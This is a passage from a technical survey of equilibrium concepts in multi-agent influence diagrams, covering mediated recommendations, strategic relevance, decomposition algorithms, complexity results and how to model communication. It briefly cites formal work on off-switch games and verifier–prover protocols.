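### Recommendations that arrive with the decision

An agent with several contexts learns a lot from its recommended policy, since the policy covers contexts it may never reach. The mediator can instead reveal each recommendation only when the agent needs it. Von Stengel and Forges defined this version for game trees in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008). The mediator chooses a move for every information set before the game starts, but a player hears the move only on reaching that information set. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) also distinguishes the two versions by what the mediator reveals.

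Fox and colleagues adapt the idea to MAIDs. Each decision $D$ gets its own variable $C_D$, which reveals only the action recommended in the context that has arisen. If an agent disobeys, the mediator gives it no further recommendations. An agent considering disobedience therefore knows less than if it had been told the whole policy, and may lose useful information later. Both effects make the obedience conditions easier to satisfy, so every correlated equilibrium outcome remains possible and others may become possible.

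Their example is a hiring game. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and sends Bob one of two signals, neither of which directly affects her payoff. Bob sees the signal but not her temperament. He gets 10 from hiring a hard worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from rejecting. A job is worth 4 to Alice if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy.

If the mediator recommends whole policies, Bob never hires anyone. Fox and colleagues derive this from 24 inequalities, but there is a shorter argument. Alice's recommended policy tells her what to send in either case. Whether she is hard-working or lazy, she wants the job and would send whichever signal gives her the better chance. Both types must therefore have the same chance $h$ of being hired. Bob's expected payoff from obeying is then

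$$\tfrac12\cdot 10h+\tfrac12\cdot 0+6(1-h)=6-h,$$

whereas rejecting everyone gives him 6. He obeys only if $h=0$, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6.

Now suppose the mediator picks one of the signals at random as a password and reveals it only to a hard-working Alice. A lazy Alice gets a recommendation independent of the password. The mediator tells Bob to hire Alice if her signal matches the password and reject her otherwise. A hard worker always sends the password, while a lazy one matches it half the time. An applicant with the right password is hard-working with probability 2/3, so hiring her is worth 20/3 to Bob, more than the 6 he gets by rejecting her. An applicant with the wrong password is certainly lazy. Alice's expected payoff is ½ · 4 + ¼ · 6 = 3.5, and Bob's is ½ · 10 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · 6 = 6.5. Both do better than in any correlated equilibrium with whole policies.

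The example depends on the password reaching only hard workers. The mediator must either know Alice's temperament or use something like a sealed envelope that only a hard worker can open. In many real hiring problems, anyone with such a test could tell the employer the result directly.

Staggered recommendations can also make equilibria easier to compute. An agent's number of deterministic policies can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram, and the obedience inequalities compare these policies in pairs. In their 2023 paper, Fox and colleagues say it is unknown whether one can always find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a MAID in polynomial time. They sketch a proof that one can do so for the staggered version if the agents have sufficient recall and the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, is bounded.

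This result concerns finding one equilibrium, and describing all of them is harder. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* shows that a polynomial number of constraints is enough to describe all extensive-form correlated equilibria of a two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no such description exists for games with chance moves, or for ordinary correlated equilibria even without chance moves.

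### A mediator who also collects reports

So far the mediator has only sent messages. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, studies a central mediator who can also receive them. In a communication equilibrium, no player expects before the game to gain by misreporting or disobeying. Myerson also defines a sequential version, in which no player could expect to gain this way at any point in the game. Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*, arrives at similar ideas by extending a game to allow communication before play and then during it.

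A hypothetical example shows how reports can help. An inventor knows whether a prototype is strong or weak, and the two are equally likely. An investor doesn't know, and can fund the project in full, pay for a trial or decline to invest. Each payoff pair lists the inventor's payoff first.

| Prototype | Fund in full | Trial | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| weak | 1, −4 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

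With no information, the investor chooses the trial, which is worth ½ to them on average. If the inventor reported honestly and the mediator passed the report on unchanged, the investor would fund strong prototypes and walk away from weak ones. But an inventor with a weak prototype would then call it strong, to get 1 instead of 0.

Instead, suppose the mediator recommends a trial whenever the report is "weak". When it is "strong", the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between recommending full funding and a trial. An inventor with a weak prototype gets 2 by being honest and an average of 1.5 by lying, while one with a strong prototype gets 2 by being honest and 1 by lying. If the mediator recommends funding, the investor knows that the prototype is strong. If the mediator recommends a trial, the prototype is strong with probability 1/3, so the trial is worth 0, the same as walking away,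 and the investor has no reason to disobey. The investor's expected payoff doubles to 1, and the inventor's rises from 1.5 to 2. The inventor would not add this noise without the mediator, because an inventor with a strong prototype always prefers to be believed.

In the diagram, the inventor's report becomes a new decision that observes the prototype, and the mediator's draw has the report as a parent, whereas in a correlated equilibrium the draw has no parents. *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games With Incomplete Information* (Forges, 1988) compares a range of devices between these two kinds, from "autonomous" ones that only send messages to ones that can receive messages at every stage. It calls the payoffs from autonomous devices "extensive form correlated equilibrium payoffs". The 2008 concept is different because an autonomous device sends its messages whatever context a player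 is in, so it would give the password even to a lazy Alice.

As with correlated equilibrium, it is enough to consider a simple form of communication. In this form, players report their private information, the mediator recommends actions, and players who have been truthful and obedient so far continue to be. *Information design in multistage games* (2023) describes this standard result and credits it to Myerson and Forges.

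Whether collecting reports or staggering recommendations works better depends on the game. Staggering works better in the game with free signals. A mediator who had to ask Alice about her temperament couldn't keep the password from a lazy Alice, because she would claim to be hard-working. Both types could again get the same chance of a job, and Bob would then hire nobody. Collecting reports works better in the inventor's game, because the inventor has no decision until someone asks for a report, so recommendations alone leave the investor with the trial.

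The table compares the concepts for finite games without absent-minded agents.

| Concept | What a decision observes besides its original parents | Does one always exist? | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in decision rules | nothing | not if agents forget too much | nobody |
| Nash equilibrium in mixed policies | the agent's own draw | yes | nobody outside the agent or team |
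| Correlated equilibrium, public signal | a draw that everyone sees | yes, if the signal may name a mixed equilibrium | whoever makes the draw, to use the agreed probabilities |
| Correlated equilibrium, private recommendations | the agent's whole recommended policy | yes | the mediator, to use the agreed probabilities and keep each agent's part secret |
| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium | the action recommended for the present context | yes | the mediator, who must also release each recommendation only in the right context |
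| Communication equilibrium | a recommendation that can depend on all the reports so far | yes | the mediator, who must also keep the reports confidential and use them only as agreed |

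## Which decision rules depend on each other, and how equilibria are computed

A shared random draw lets a forgetful agent coordinate its decision rules, which restores an equilibrium. Some forgetful agents don't need the draw because they can choose their rules one at a time without revising earlier ones. Whether an agent can do this depends on which rules it must know to choose the others well, and the arrows of a MAID show these dependencies. Knowing them also makes it possible to solve a large game in pieces.

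### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if an agent needs to know the rule at the first to optimise the rule at the second. In their patio example, Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling a tree doctor when she decides whether to poison his tree, because poisoning it achieves less if he calls a doctor whenever it looks ill. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he can see the tree's condition, and its chance of surviving the winter depends only on that condition and on whether he calls the doctor.

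More precisely, $D'$ is relevant to $D$ if there are two policy profiles $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in the rule at $D'$, and a rule at $D$ that is optimal under $\pi$, such that every rule at $D$ that is optimal under $\pi'$ differs from that rule in some context that can arise under $\pi$. The change at $D'$ then forces the agent to change what its rule at $D$ prescribes in a context that could already arise.

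The restriction to rows in use affects which rules count as relevant. In the game with two taxis, suppose the first always parks at the cheap hotel and the second always parks at the expensive one, wherever the first parks. If the first taxi switches to the expensive hotel, the second's rule is no longer optimal. But the second only needs to change a row that was previously unused, and it could have filled in that row correctly from the start. The first taxi's rule is therefore not relevant to the second's.

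Koller and Milch's 2001 definition omits this restriction. Hammond et al. and Fox et al. include one, but they apply it to the contexts that can arise after the change, where it has no effect. Read literally, all these definitions make the first taxi's rule relevant to the second's, although Hammond et al. correctly say that it isn't.

### The graphical test

Koller and Milch also give a test for relevance, called s-reachability, that needs only the graph. It uses d-separation, a method for finding out from a Bayesian network which variables are independent given what one already knows. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The path is open unless a node along it blocks it:

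- In a chain $X\to Y\to Z$ or a fork $X\leftarrow Y\to Z$, the middle node blocks the path if one knows its value.
- In a collider $X\to Y\leftarrow Z$, the middle node blocks the path unless one knows its value or the value of something downstream of it.

At a collider, by contrast, two independent causes become dependent once one observes their effect. If poison or drought can make a tree ill, ruling out poison makes drought more likely, but only for someone who knows that the tree is ill. Two variables are independent given what one knows if every path between them is blocked.

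To test whether the rule at $D'$ is relevant to agent $i$'s decision $D$, add a new parent $\hat D'$ to $D'$, whose values stand for the possible rules there. Then treat $D$ and its parents as known, and look for an open path from $\hat D'$ to any of agent $i$'s payoffs downstream of $D$. If there is one, $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$:

$$\hat D'\;\not\perp\;U^i\cap \mathrm{Desc}_D\;\big|\;D,\mathrm{Pa}_D ,$$

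where $\mathrm{Desc}_D$ is the set of variables downstream of $D$. The test works because an optimal rule picks, in each context, the action with the highest expected downstream payoff. If the rule at $D'$ can't affect that expectation once the context and the action are given, it can't affect which action is best.

In the hiring game, the worker knows $T$ and $D_W$. The path $\hat D_F\to D_F\to U_W$ contains neither, so it is open and the firm's rule is relevant to the worker's. The worker has to consider the firm's rule because a degree is worth getting only if the firm rewards it.

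The firm knows $D_W$ and $D_F$ but not $T$. The path $\hat D_W\to D_W\leftarrow T\to U_F$ is therefore also open, since $D_W$ is a collider. The firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but it needs the worker's rule to infer temperament from the degree. Each rule is therefore relevant to the other.

This result depends on what the firm sees. If the firm could see temperament, $T$ would block the path and the worker's rule would no longer be relevant to the firm's. If the firm saw neither temperament nor the degree, the unobserved collider $D_W$ would block the path instead.

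Even when the firm sees nothing, the test still counts its rule as relevant to the worker's rule, because $U_W$ depends on both choices. But with the payoffs used here, the worker doesn't need to know the firm's rule, since a degree adds the same cost whether or not the firm hires. The graph shows this if we split $U_W$ into a payoff for the job, with parent $D_F$, and a cost of the degree, with parents $T$ and $D_W$. Only the cost is then downstream of $D_W$, and no open path connects the cost to the firm's rule.

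The test has this limit in general. Koller and Milch show that a rule that is not s-reachable is never relevant, but they show only that an s-reachable rule is relevant for some choice of probabilities and payoffs in the same graph. No test that uses only the graph can do better. The test is also fast, finding every s-reachable pair in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes in the diagram.

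The order of moves does not reliably indicate relevance. In an example from Koller and Milch, two agents move at the same time, but only one has a payoff that depends on the other's choice, so only that agent needs to know the other's rule. In the hiring game, by contrast, the firm moves second and sees the worker's action, yet each side needs to know the other's rule.

### Rules as nodes in the graph

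Fox and colleagues' mechanised graph, which showed the difference between forgetful and absent-minded agents, also displays relevance. Besides a node for each decision rule, it has a node for the probabilities of each chance variable and for each payoff function. An arrow runs into a decision rule from every rule, probability distribution or payoff function that is relevant to it, according to the same graphical test. If we keep only the decision rules and the arrows between them, we get the relevance graph. (Some papers draw its arrows in the opposite direction.)

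In one of their examples, an autonomous taxi knows whether it has completed its quota of journeys and decides whether to offer Alice a discount. Alice sees the price but not whether the taxi has met its quota, and accepts or declines. If she declines and the taxi is below its quota, the taxi pays a penalty. The taxi's rule depends on its own payoffs and on Alice's rule, while her rule depends only on her own payoffs. Neither rule depends on how likely the taxi is to have met its quota, because the taxi knows whether it has and the quota doesn't affect Alice's payoffs.

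In the hiring game, the firm's rule also depends on the proportion of hard workers. Workers know their own temperament, so this proportion affects their rule only through the firm's rule.

The mechanised graph can contain cycles, even though the original diagram cannot. In the hiring game, arrows run in both directions between the two decision rules, which means that neither side can work out its best rule before knowing the other's. The cycle doesn't imply that anything happens before its own cause.

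### Remembering enough

An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own decision rules contain no cycle, and a game has sufficient recall if every agent does. A game has sufficient information if the arrows among all agents' decision rules contain no cycle. These definitions assume that each decision has its own rule, so they don't cover absent-minded agents.

Perfect recall implies sufficient recall. At each decision, an agent with perfect recall knows its earlier actions and everything it observed when choosing them. These values block every path from an earlier decision rule to the agent's later payoffs, so arrows among the agent's rules can only run from later decisions to earlier ones. Similarly, perfect information implies sufficient information.

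The weaker conditions still guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Fox and colleagues state that a MAID with sufficient information has one in deterministic policies, and a MAID with sufficient recall has one in decision rules. They prove the first result and credit the second to Hammond and colleagues' 2023 paper.

To see how an acyclic order helps, suppose an agent has rules $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$, numbered so that each depends only on those before it. Let the other agents' rules be fixed. The agent first finds the best $\pi_1$, using arbitrary rules at its other decisions that give every action some probability. It then fixes $\pi_1$ and finds the best $\pi_2$, and finally the best $\pi_3$. For any alternative policy $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3)$,

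$$EU(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3)\le EU(\pi_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3)\le EU(\pi_1,\pi_2,\sigma_3)\le EU(\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3).$$

Each step replaces a rule with one that is optimal whatever rules come after it, so a single pass gives the agent a best response. If the relevance arrows among all agents' rules form no cycles, one pass through every decision in the game finds an equilibrium, and each rule can be deterministic.

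In a game with sufficient recall, different agents' rules may still depend on each other in a circle, in which case one pass isn't enough to compute them. One can prove that a Nash equilibrium exists by first requiring every agent to choose every action with at least a small probability. This restricted game has a single-decision equilibrium. Every possible context has positive probability in it, so each rule is optimal in all of them, and the same chain of inequalities shows that no agent can gain by changing several rules at once. As the minimum probabilities shrink to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges. Expected utility is continuous, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

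The minimum probabilities rule out policies like "stop, then −1" in the stop-or-go example.

### What an agent can afford to forget

Suppose a gardener decides whether to water a plant, and the next day sees whether it is healthy or wilted and decides whether to repot it. By then the gardener has forgotten about the watering. Watering costs 1 and raises the chance of a healthy plant from 0.4 to 0.9. The final payoff depends only on the plant's condition and the repotting:

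| Condition the next day | Leave alone | Repot |
|---|---|---|
| healthy | 10 | 6 |
| wilted | 0 | 5 |

The gardener lacks perfect recall because no arrow runs from the watering decision to the repotting decision. But the plant's condition blocks the path from the watering rule to the final payoff, so the gardener doesn't need to know that rule when deciding whether to repot. The best rule is to repot the plant only if it is wilted. Given this rule, watering is worth $0.9\cdot10+0.1\cdot5-1=8.5$ and not watering is worth $0.4\cdot10+0.6\cdot5=7$, so the gardener should water. Remembering the watering would not improve either decision.

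If repotting a recently watered plant damaged its roots, the final payoff would also depend directly on the watering. Each rule would then be relevant to the other, and the gardener would no longer have sufficient recall.

The patio game shows the same difference. If Alice remembers whether she poisoned the tree, the game has sufficient information, although neither neighbour sees everything the other has seen or done. Bob's rule depends on no other rule, assuming he cares only about the tree and the doctor's fee. Alice's rule for building the patio depends on Bob's, because she has to judge the tree's condition from whether a doctor visits. Her rule for poisoning the tree depends on both other rules. Bob's rule is therefore solved first, then Alice's patio rule, then her poisoning rule, which is neither the order of play nor its reverse.

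If Alice forgets whether she used poison, her chance of getting a sea view depends on how likely her earlier rule made poisoning. The poisoning rule then becomes relevant to the patio rule, as well as the other way round, so she lacks sufficient recall.

Forgetful Bob in matching pennies also lacks sufficient recall, because his payoff depends on both of his choices and he makes each without seeing the other. The two managers choosing suppliers lack it too when treated as one agent, but their problem has an equilibrium in which both choose the new supplier. Without sufficient recall, an equilibrium in decision rules may still exist, but is not guaranteed.

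### Solving a game in pieces

If the relevance graph has cycles, one can still separate the rules that depend on each other in a circle from the rest. Koller and Milch's algorithm works as follows:

1. Test every pair of decisions for s-reachability and draw the relevance graph.
2. Group the decisions so that two are in the same group exactly when each depends on the other, directly or through a chain of others. Graph theorists call these groups strongly connected components.
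3. Put the groups in an order in which each comes after those it depends on. This is always possible, because groups that depended on each other in a circle would have been a single group.
4. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that uses all its actions.
5. Take the first group and treat all the other decisions as chance variables with their current rules. Find an equilibrium of this smaller game and substitute it for the group's arbitrary rules.
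6. Do the same for each remaining group in turn.

When the algorithm reaches a group, it has already solved everything the group depends on. The rules it hasn't solved yet are still arbitrary, but they don't affect the group's best choices. If a group contains one decision, the algorithm picks the best action in each context. A larger group is a game in itself, which the algorithm converts to a tree and passes to a standard solver.

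The road-building game decomposes into pairs of owners across from each other. The owners in a pair choose without seeing each other's choice, so their decision rules depend on each other. Their rules also depend on those of the next pair to the south, but not on those of the pair to the north, whose buildings they can see. The algorithm therefore solves one pair at a time, starting at the southern end and working north.

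With three values per variable, as before, the tree for all 20 plots has $3^{40}$ leaves, or about $1.2\times10^{19}$. Each pair's smaller game involves two buildings to the north, two pieces of private information and two choices, so its tree has only $3^6=729$ leaves. The northernmost pair has no earlier buildings to observe, so its tree has 81 leaves. The ten trees have 6,642 leaves in total. Each additional pair adds 729 leaves to this total, whereas it would multiply the size of the single tree for the whole game by 81.

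Koller and Milch call the savings exponential for certain classes of games in their 2001 paper and substantial in their 2003 article. Leaf counts measure only part of the work, since the algorithm must also compute the probabilities and payoffs for each smaller game. Hammond and colleagues say that their version of the algorithm is never slower than solving the full tree and is often exponentially faster.

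The method does not reduce computation in the hiring game, because the two decision rules depend on each other and form one group. The solver must therefore be run on the whole game.

Hammond and colleagues implemented their version in PyCID, an open-source Python library. PyCID draws a diagram's relevance graph, finds the groups and can convert the diagram into a tree for Gambit, a widely used program for solving games. It can also find all deterministic equilibria that are optimal in every self-contained part of the game. When two actions tie, it continues with a separate copy of the partial solution for each.

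### Tracing an equilibrium from an easier game

Koller and Milch's algorithm uses the diagram to divide a game into groups, but uses an ordinary game tree within each group. Blum and colleagues' algorithm also uses the diagram's structure within a group. It adapts a continuation method by Govindan and Wilson, which changes the game until it has an obvious equilibrium, then gradually reverses the change while tracking the equilibrium.

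Matching pennies, played for a stake of 1, gives a small example. Pay each player a bonus $\beta$ for choosing heads. If $\beta$ is greater than 2, both choose heads whatever the other does. Let $m$ be the probability that the matcher, who wins if the coins match, chooses heads, and let $a$ be the same probability for the other player. As $\beta$ falls, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Bonus | Matcher's $m$ | Other player's $a$ |
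|---|---|---|
| $\beta>2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\beta=2$ | 1 | anything from 1 down to 0 |
| $0\le\beta<2$ | $(2+\beta)/4$ | $(2-\beta)/4$ |

When the bonus reaches 0, both probabilities are 1/2, which is the equilibrium of the original game. At $\beta=2$, the solution changes along the path while the bonus stays the same, so lowering the bonus in fixed steps would make the solution jump. The method avoids this by following the path, varying both the solution and the bonus.

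In general, let $w$ be a list of numbers describing the solution and let $\lambda$ measure the change to the game, from 1 for the easy game to 0 for the original. The method writes the equilibrium conditions as $F(w,\lambda)=0$ and moves in a direction that keeps them true,

$$\nabla_w F\,dw+\nabla_\lambda F\,d\lambda=0 .$$

The step that takes the most computation is calculating how expected payoffs respond to small changes in the agents' policies. Blum and colleagues do this with standard inference methods for Bayesian networks, which can exploit independence between variables without building the whole game tree. Their method for MAIDs represents policies as realisation plans, so it assumes perfect recall.

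The method looks for exact equilibria and is guaranteed to find at least one, though it may find more. Blum and colleagues report that it solves much larger MAIDs than earlier methods could. They also point out that an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating, need not be close to any exact one.

### How hard the problems are

Some calculations remain hard even with a fast test for relevance. Researchers usually describe their difficulty with complexity classes, which group problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if one can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence, and in coNP if the same is true of a "no" answer. The class PP includes questions such as whether an event in a Bayesian network has a probability above some threshold. A superscript PP means that the checker can get the answer to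 any such question in a single step. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially more time. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

Fox and colleagues obtain these results for policies made up of decision rules:

| Question | In general | Special cases |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get more than a given payoff against the others' fixed policies? | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete | NP-complete if treewidth is bounded; PP-complete if the agent has few decisions with few parents |
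| Is a given profile a Nash equilibrium? | coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete | coNP-complete if treewidth is bounded; still coNP-hard without chance variables |
| Does the game have a Nash equilibrium? | NEXPTIME-hard | always yes with sufficient recall; NEXPTIME-complete without chance variables |

Answering the best-response question requires computing probabilities in the diagram and searching through the agent's policies, and both can be hard. Bounding treewidth makes the probabilities easy to compute, and limiting the agent's decisions and their parents makes the search easy, so the whole problem is generally tractable only with both restrictions.

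An agent that can answer the payoff question quickly can also find a best response quickly, provided its decisions have few parents. It first asks the question for different payoffs to narrow down the highest one it can get. Then, for each of its decisions in turn, it tries the deterministic rules and keeps one that still allows that payoff. In a game with sufficient information, doing this once for each decision in relevance order gives a deterministic equilibrium in polynomial time.

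Sufficient information makes an equilibrium easier to find, but Fox and colleagues show that checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium remains coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard in such games. Without limits on the diagram, even one agent's best response can be hard to compute.

An equilibrium in mixed policies always exists, but finding one is hard for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method for finding it. Blum and colleagues prove that deciding whether a MAID has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, even if each variable has at most five parents.

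Tewolde and colleagues showed that deciding whether an equilibrium exists with absent-minded agents can be hard, even when testing only one decision rule at a time.

### Relevance between learning agents

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses relevance graphs to judge which methods can train a team of agents that learn by trial and error to increase a reward. If each agent's best rule depends on the other's, agents that learn separately can end up with rules that work poorly together. The paper treats a cyclic relevance graph as a sign of this problem and an acyclic one as a sign that more learning methods should work.

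The paper compares agents that coordinate with no outside guidance, agents that all receive signals from a central coordinator, and a team in which only one agent receives guidance. In its diagrams, the relevance graph is cyclic without guidance and acyclic in the other two cases. This supports the paper's proposal to guide a single agent, which would take fewer resources than guiding them all. The paper reports that experiments, including some with the cooperative card game Hanabi, agree with the analysis.

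However, a signal alone does not remove a cycle. If two agents move at the same time and each one's payoff depends on both actions, each still needs to know the other's rule, whatever signals they receive. Whether a graph is acyclic therefore depends on which payoffs the modeller connects to which decisions. A game with a cycle can still have a solution, as the hiring game shows. According to the paper, training the agents' rules together can deal with cycles.

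### Subgames and unused threats

Relevance also helps rule out equilibria that depend on implausible behaviour in unused contexts. Hammond and colleagues define a subgame of a MAID as a part of the diagram that one can solve on its own. It must include every variable whose rule, probabilities or payoffs are relevant to a decision inside it, and every variable on a directed path between two variables inside it. Each possible set of values for the variables outside it gives a separate game. A subgame is proper if it is smaller than the whole game.

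A policy profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the game with two taxis, the second taxi's decision and payoff form a proper subgame for each choice the first might make. In one equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to always take the expensive hotel, which keeps the first away. This equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because the policy isn't optimal if the first taxi has parked there. Of the game's three deterministic equilibria, only the one found by working backwards is subgame perfect.

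A diagram can have more subgames than the corresponding tree. When Alice responds to the taxi's price without knowing its quota, her decision can't be a subgame of the tree, because she can't tell apart branches with different quotas. In the diagram, the quota isn't relevant to her decision, so one can solve her response separately. Subgame perfection in a diagram can therefore rule out behaviour that it allows in the tree. However, forgetful agents may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, as in Fox's game with a guesser.

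The hiring game has no proper subgame that contains a decision, because any subgame containing either the worker's or the firm's decision must also contain the other's decision, the payoffs and the worker's temperament. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, including those in which nobody goes to university because the firm would rarely hire a graduate.

Trembling-hand perfection is a test of agents' choices in contexts that would otherwise never occur. To make these contexts occur, we restrict the game so that each agent must choose every action in every context with at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these restricted games along some sequence of minimum probabilities that shrinks to zero.

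Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two security agencies that each decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other. Both "neither attacks" and "both attack" are Nash equilibria. An agency gains nothing by attacking if the other won't attack, but it does better by attacking if the other might. If there is even a tiny chance of an accidental attack, only "both attack" remains an equilibrium.

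In the hiring game, suppose that nobody intends to go to university, but hard workers go by mistake with probability $\varepsilon_h$ and lazy ones with probability $\varepsilon_\ell$. Half of all workers are of each type, so the weight of hiring a graduate is

$$\tfrac12\cdot2\,\varepsilon_h-\tfrac12\cdot3\,\varepsilon_\ell=\varepsilon_h-\tfrac32\,\varepsilon_\ell .$$

The firm is willing to reject graduates if this is at most 0, which means that lazy workers make the mistake at least 2/3 as often as hard-working ones. For example, if $\varepsilon_h=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_\ell=0.02$, a graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3. The firm then rejects graduates as often as it can, and no worker has a reason to study. As the mistakes become rarer at a fixed ratio, the policies approach the equilibrium in which nobody studies and the firm hires nobody. If $\varepsilon_\ell/\varepsilon_h$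 is exactly 2/3, the firm is indifferent, so the equilibria in which it would hire a graduate with probability below 1/5 also survive.

If $\varepsilon_h=0.03$ and $\varepsilon_\ell=0.01$ instead, a graduate is hard-working with probability 3/4, and the firm gains 0.75 on average by hiring one. Hard workers would then want to study, so the equilibrium does not survive these mistakes. But trembling-hand perfection only requires it to survive one pattern of mistakes, which the modeller may choose.

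Ruling out these equilibria requires a reason to expect hard workers to deviate more often than lazy ones, such as that only hard workers could gain from a degree. A firm that reasoned this way would hire any graduate, so hard workers would go to university.

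## Specifying who can send what to whom

In the hiring game, a worker can show the firm that they are hard-working by getting a degree, but this is expensive. Agents can often just tell each other things instead. A diagram can represent a message as an ordinary decision node that agents can observe when making other decisions. The node's domain is the finite set of things the sender can say.

The arrows into a message variable limit what the sender can report, since a message can't depend on anything the sender doesn't see. The arrows out of it show which decisions can depend on the message. Suppose the worker can also tell the firm either "I am hard-working" or "I am lazy". This adds a decision with an arrow from $T$ and an arrow to $D_F$, so the firm has four contexts instead of two. The diagram doesn't require the worker to tell the truth. Like a degree, the claim is evidence of temperament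 only if hard-working and lazy workers make it with different probabilities.

A communication domain specifies which messages agents can send, who can send them and when, and at which decisions agents observe them. Depending on the paper, it is called a message system, a protocol, or a communication structure or topology, or is treated as part of an information structure.

A conversation needs a new message variable for every turn because a diagram has no cycles. Two messages are simultaneous if neither sender sees the other's message before choosing their own.

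A plain message variable lets the sender choose any value in any context, so lying is always possible. If agents can only show genuine documents, the receiver should instead observe a chance variable whose value is the document if the sender shows it and "nothing" otherwise. Liu, You and Zhang (2026) model sharing this way in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*. Each agent's communication action selects which parts of its private record of observations and actions the others see. The others also see the selection, so they know which parts the agent withheld.

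A similar variable can represent links that open and close. In *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026), a learned rule chooses a new communication graph for a team of language models in every round, with limits on how many links each model can have. The arrows of a MAID are fixed before play, so one would draw every link that might open and give each a variable that passes on the message only if the link is open.

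### From one message each to long conversations

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple communication domain. A human and an AI assistant have the same payoff but different private observations. The assistant can take a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the assistant off. In the version with communication, each player sends the other one message after making its own observation. They send these messages simultaneously, before either player acts. In a diagram of this game, each message has an arrow from the sender's observation and an arrow to the other player's action.

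Only the number of available messages matters, because messages don't affect payoffs directly and the receiver can adapt to any change of wording. Garber and colleagues therefore call one pair of message sets more expressive than another if it gives each player at least as many messages. A player with only one possible message can't communicate anything through it. A player has "unbounded communication" if it has at least as many messages as possible observations, because it can then use a different message for each observation. A team gains nothing from having more messages than that.

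Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) need a richer way to specify communication in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, which studies a trusted but limited verifier that questions powerful but untrusted provers, for example to decide whether a piece of code meets its specification. Their "messaging games" have message sets, channels and a mechanism. A channel is a group of agents who see everything sent in it, and the mechanism determines who may send a message in each channel at each time, possibly at random. In a diagram, a message has arrows to the later decisions of everyone in its channel. Agents may not know which other member of a channel sent a message, and a diagram can represent this with a variable that passes on the message without the sender's name. The diagram also needs a maximum length for the exchange, because the verifier decides when to stop.

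Channels and rounds affect what the verifier can check, at least in theory. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, a verifier that receives one message from one prover before deciding can check problems in NP. Allowing many rounds extends this to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Their protocol with a second prover reaches NEXP (also called NEXPTIME). A second prover on a separate channel helps because the verifier can check one prover's answers against the other's. Adding a prover is not enough by itself, since an earlier debate protocol with two provers and many rounds only reaches PSPACE.

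*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who consults several AI systems whose providers have their own goals. In each of $R$ rounds, the user sends every system a separate message and gets a reply from each. Each system sees only its own conversation with the user, but the user can base a question to one system on what another has said.

The providers commit to their systems' rules before the conversations start, and the user knows those rules. An ordinary message variable doesn't capture this, because the receiver sees the message but not the rule behind it. To represent the commitment, the diagram has to include the choice of rule as a decision that the user observes. This decision has many options even for a small system. If the system observes one of three facts and answers yes or no to one of two questions, it has six contexts and $2^6=64$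 deterministic rules.

The number of messages also matters for whether this game has an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues explain that if a system can tell the user everything needed to choose the best action, an equilibrium exists whenever there are at least two providers. If two of them disclose everything, neither can change the user's action by withholding information. They also describe a result by Hossain and colleagues that when no provider can disclose everything alone, a large enough set of messages sometimes lets a group do so together, even if any one member deviates. These arguments show that enough messages can guarantee an equilibrium, but not that too few prevent one.

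### The cost of longer messages

A message of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $q$ has $q^L$ possible values, so any decision that observes the message has $q^L$ times as many contexts. With 26 letters and a space, a message of ten symbols has $27^{10}$ possible values, or about 206 trillion. The receiver's decision rule needs a row for each one, even if the receiver only has to answer yes or no.

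The number of possible conversations grows in the same way. In the game with several AI systems, if the user has $R$ rounds with each of $k$ systems and there are $|M|$ possible messages, the conversations can go in $|M|^{2Rk}$ ways. With ten possible messages, three rounds and two systems, there are already a trillion possibilities.

A neural network avoids storing such a table by computing each row from a fixed set of parameters. It can represent only some decision rules, so the best of these may not be a best response among all rules. Hammond and Adam-Day define equilibria in terms of the parameters. They also define a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its parameters within a given region. This is a weaker condition, since a change outside that region might still help.

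### How long a note to oneself has to be

Whether a game has a Nash equilibrium can depend on the number of possible messages. The following result, which extends the matching-pennies game with forgetful Bob, is derived here and is not a published theorem.

Bob picks one of $k$ numbers, where $k$ is at least 2, and writes himself one of $m$ possible notes. Later he picks a number again, but he has forgotten his first pick and sees only the note. Alice guesses a number without seeing anything. Bob wins 1 from her if his two picks agree and differ from her guess, and otherwise he loses 1 to her. If $k=2$ and $m=1$, the note carries no information and this is the original game, which has no equilibrium in decision rules. In general, an equilibrium exists exactly when $m\ge k$.

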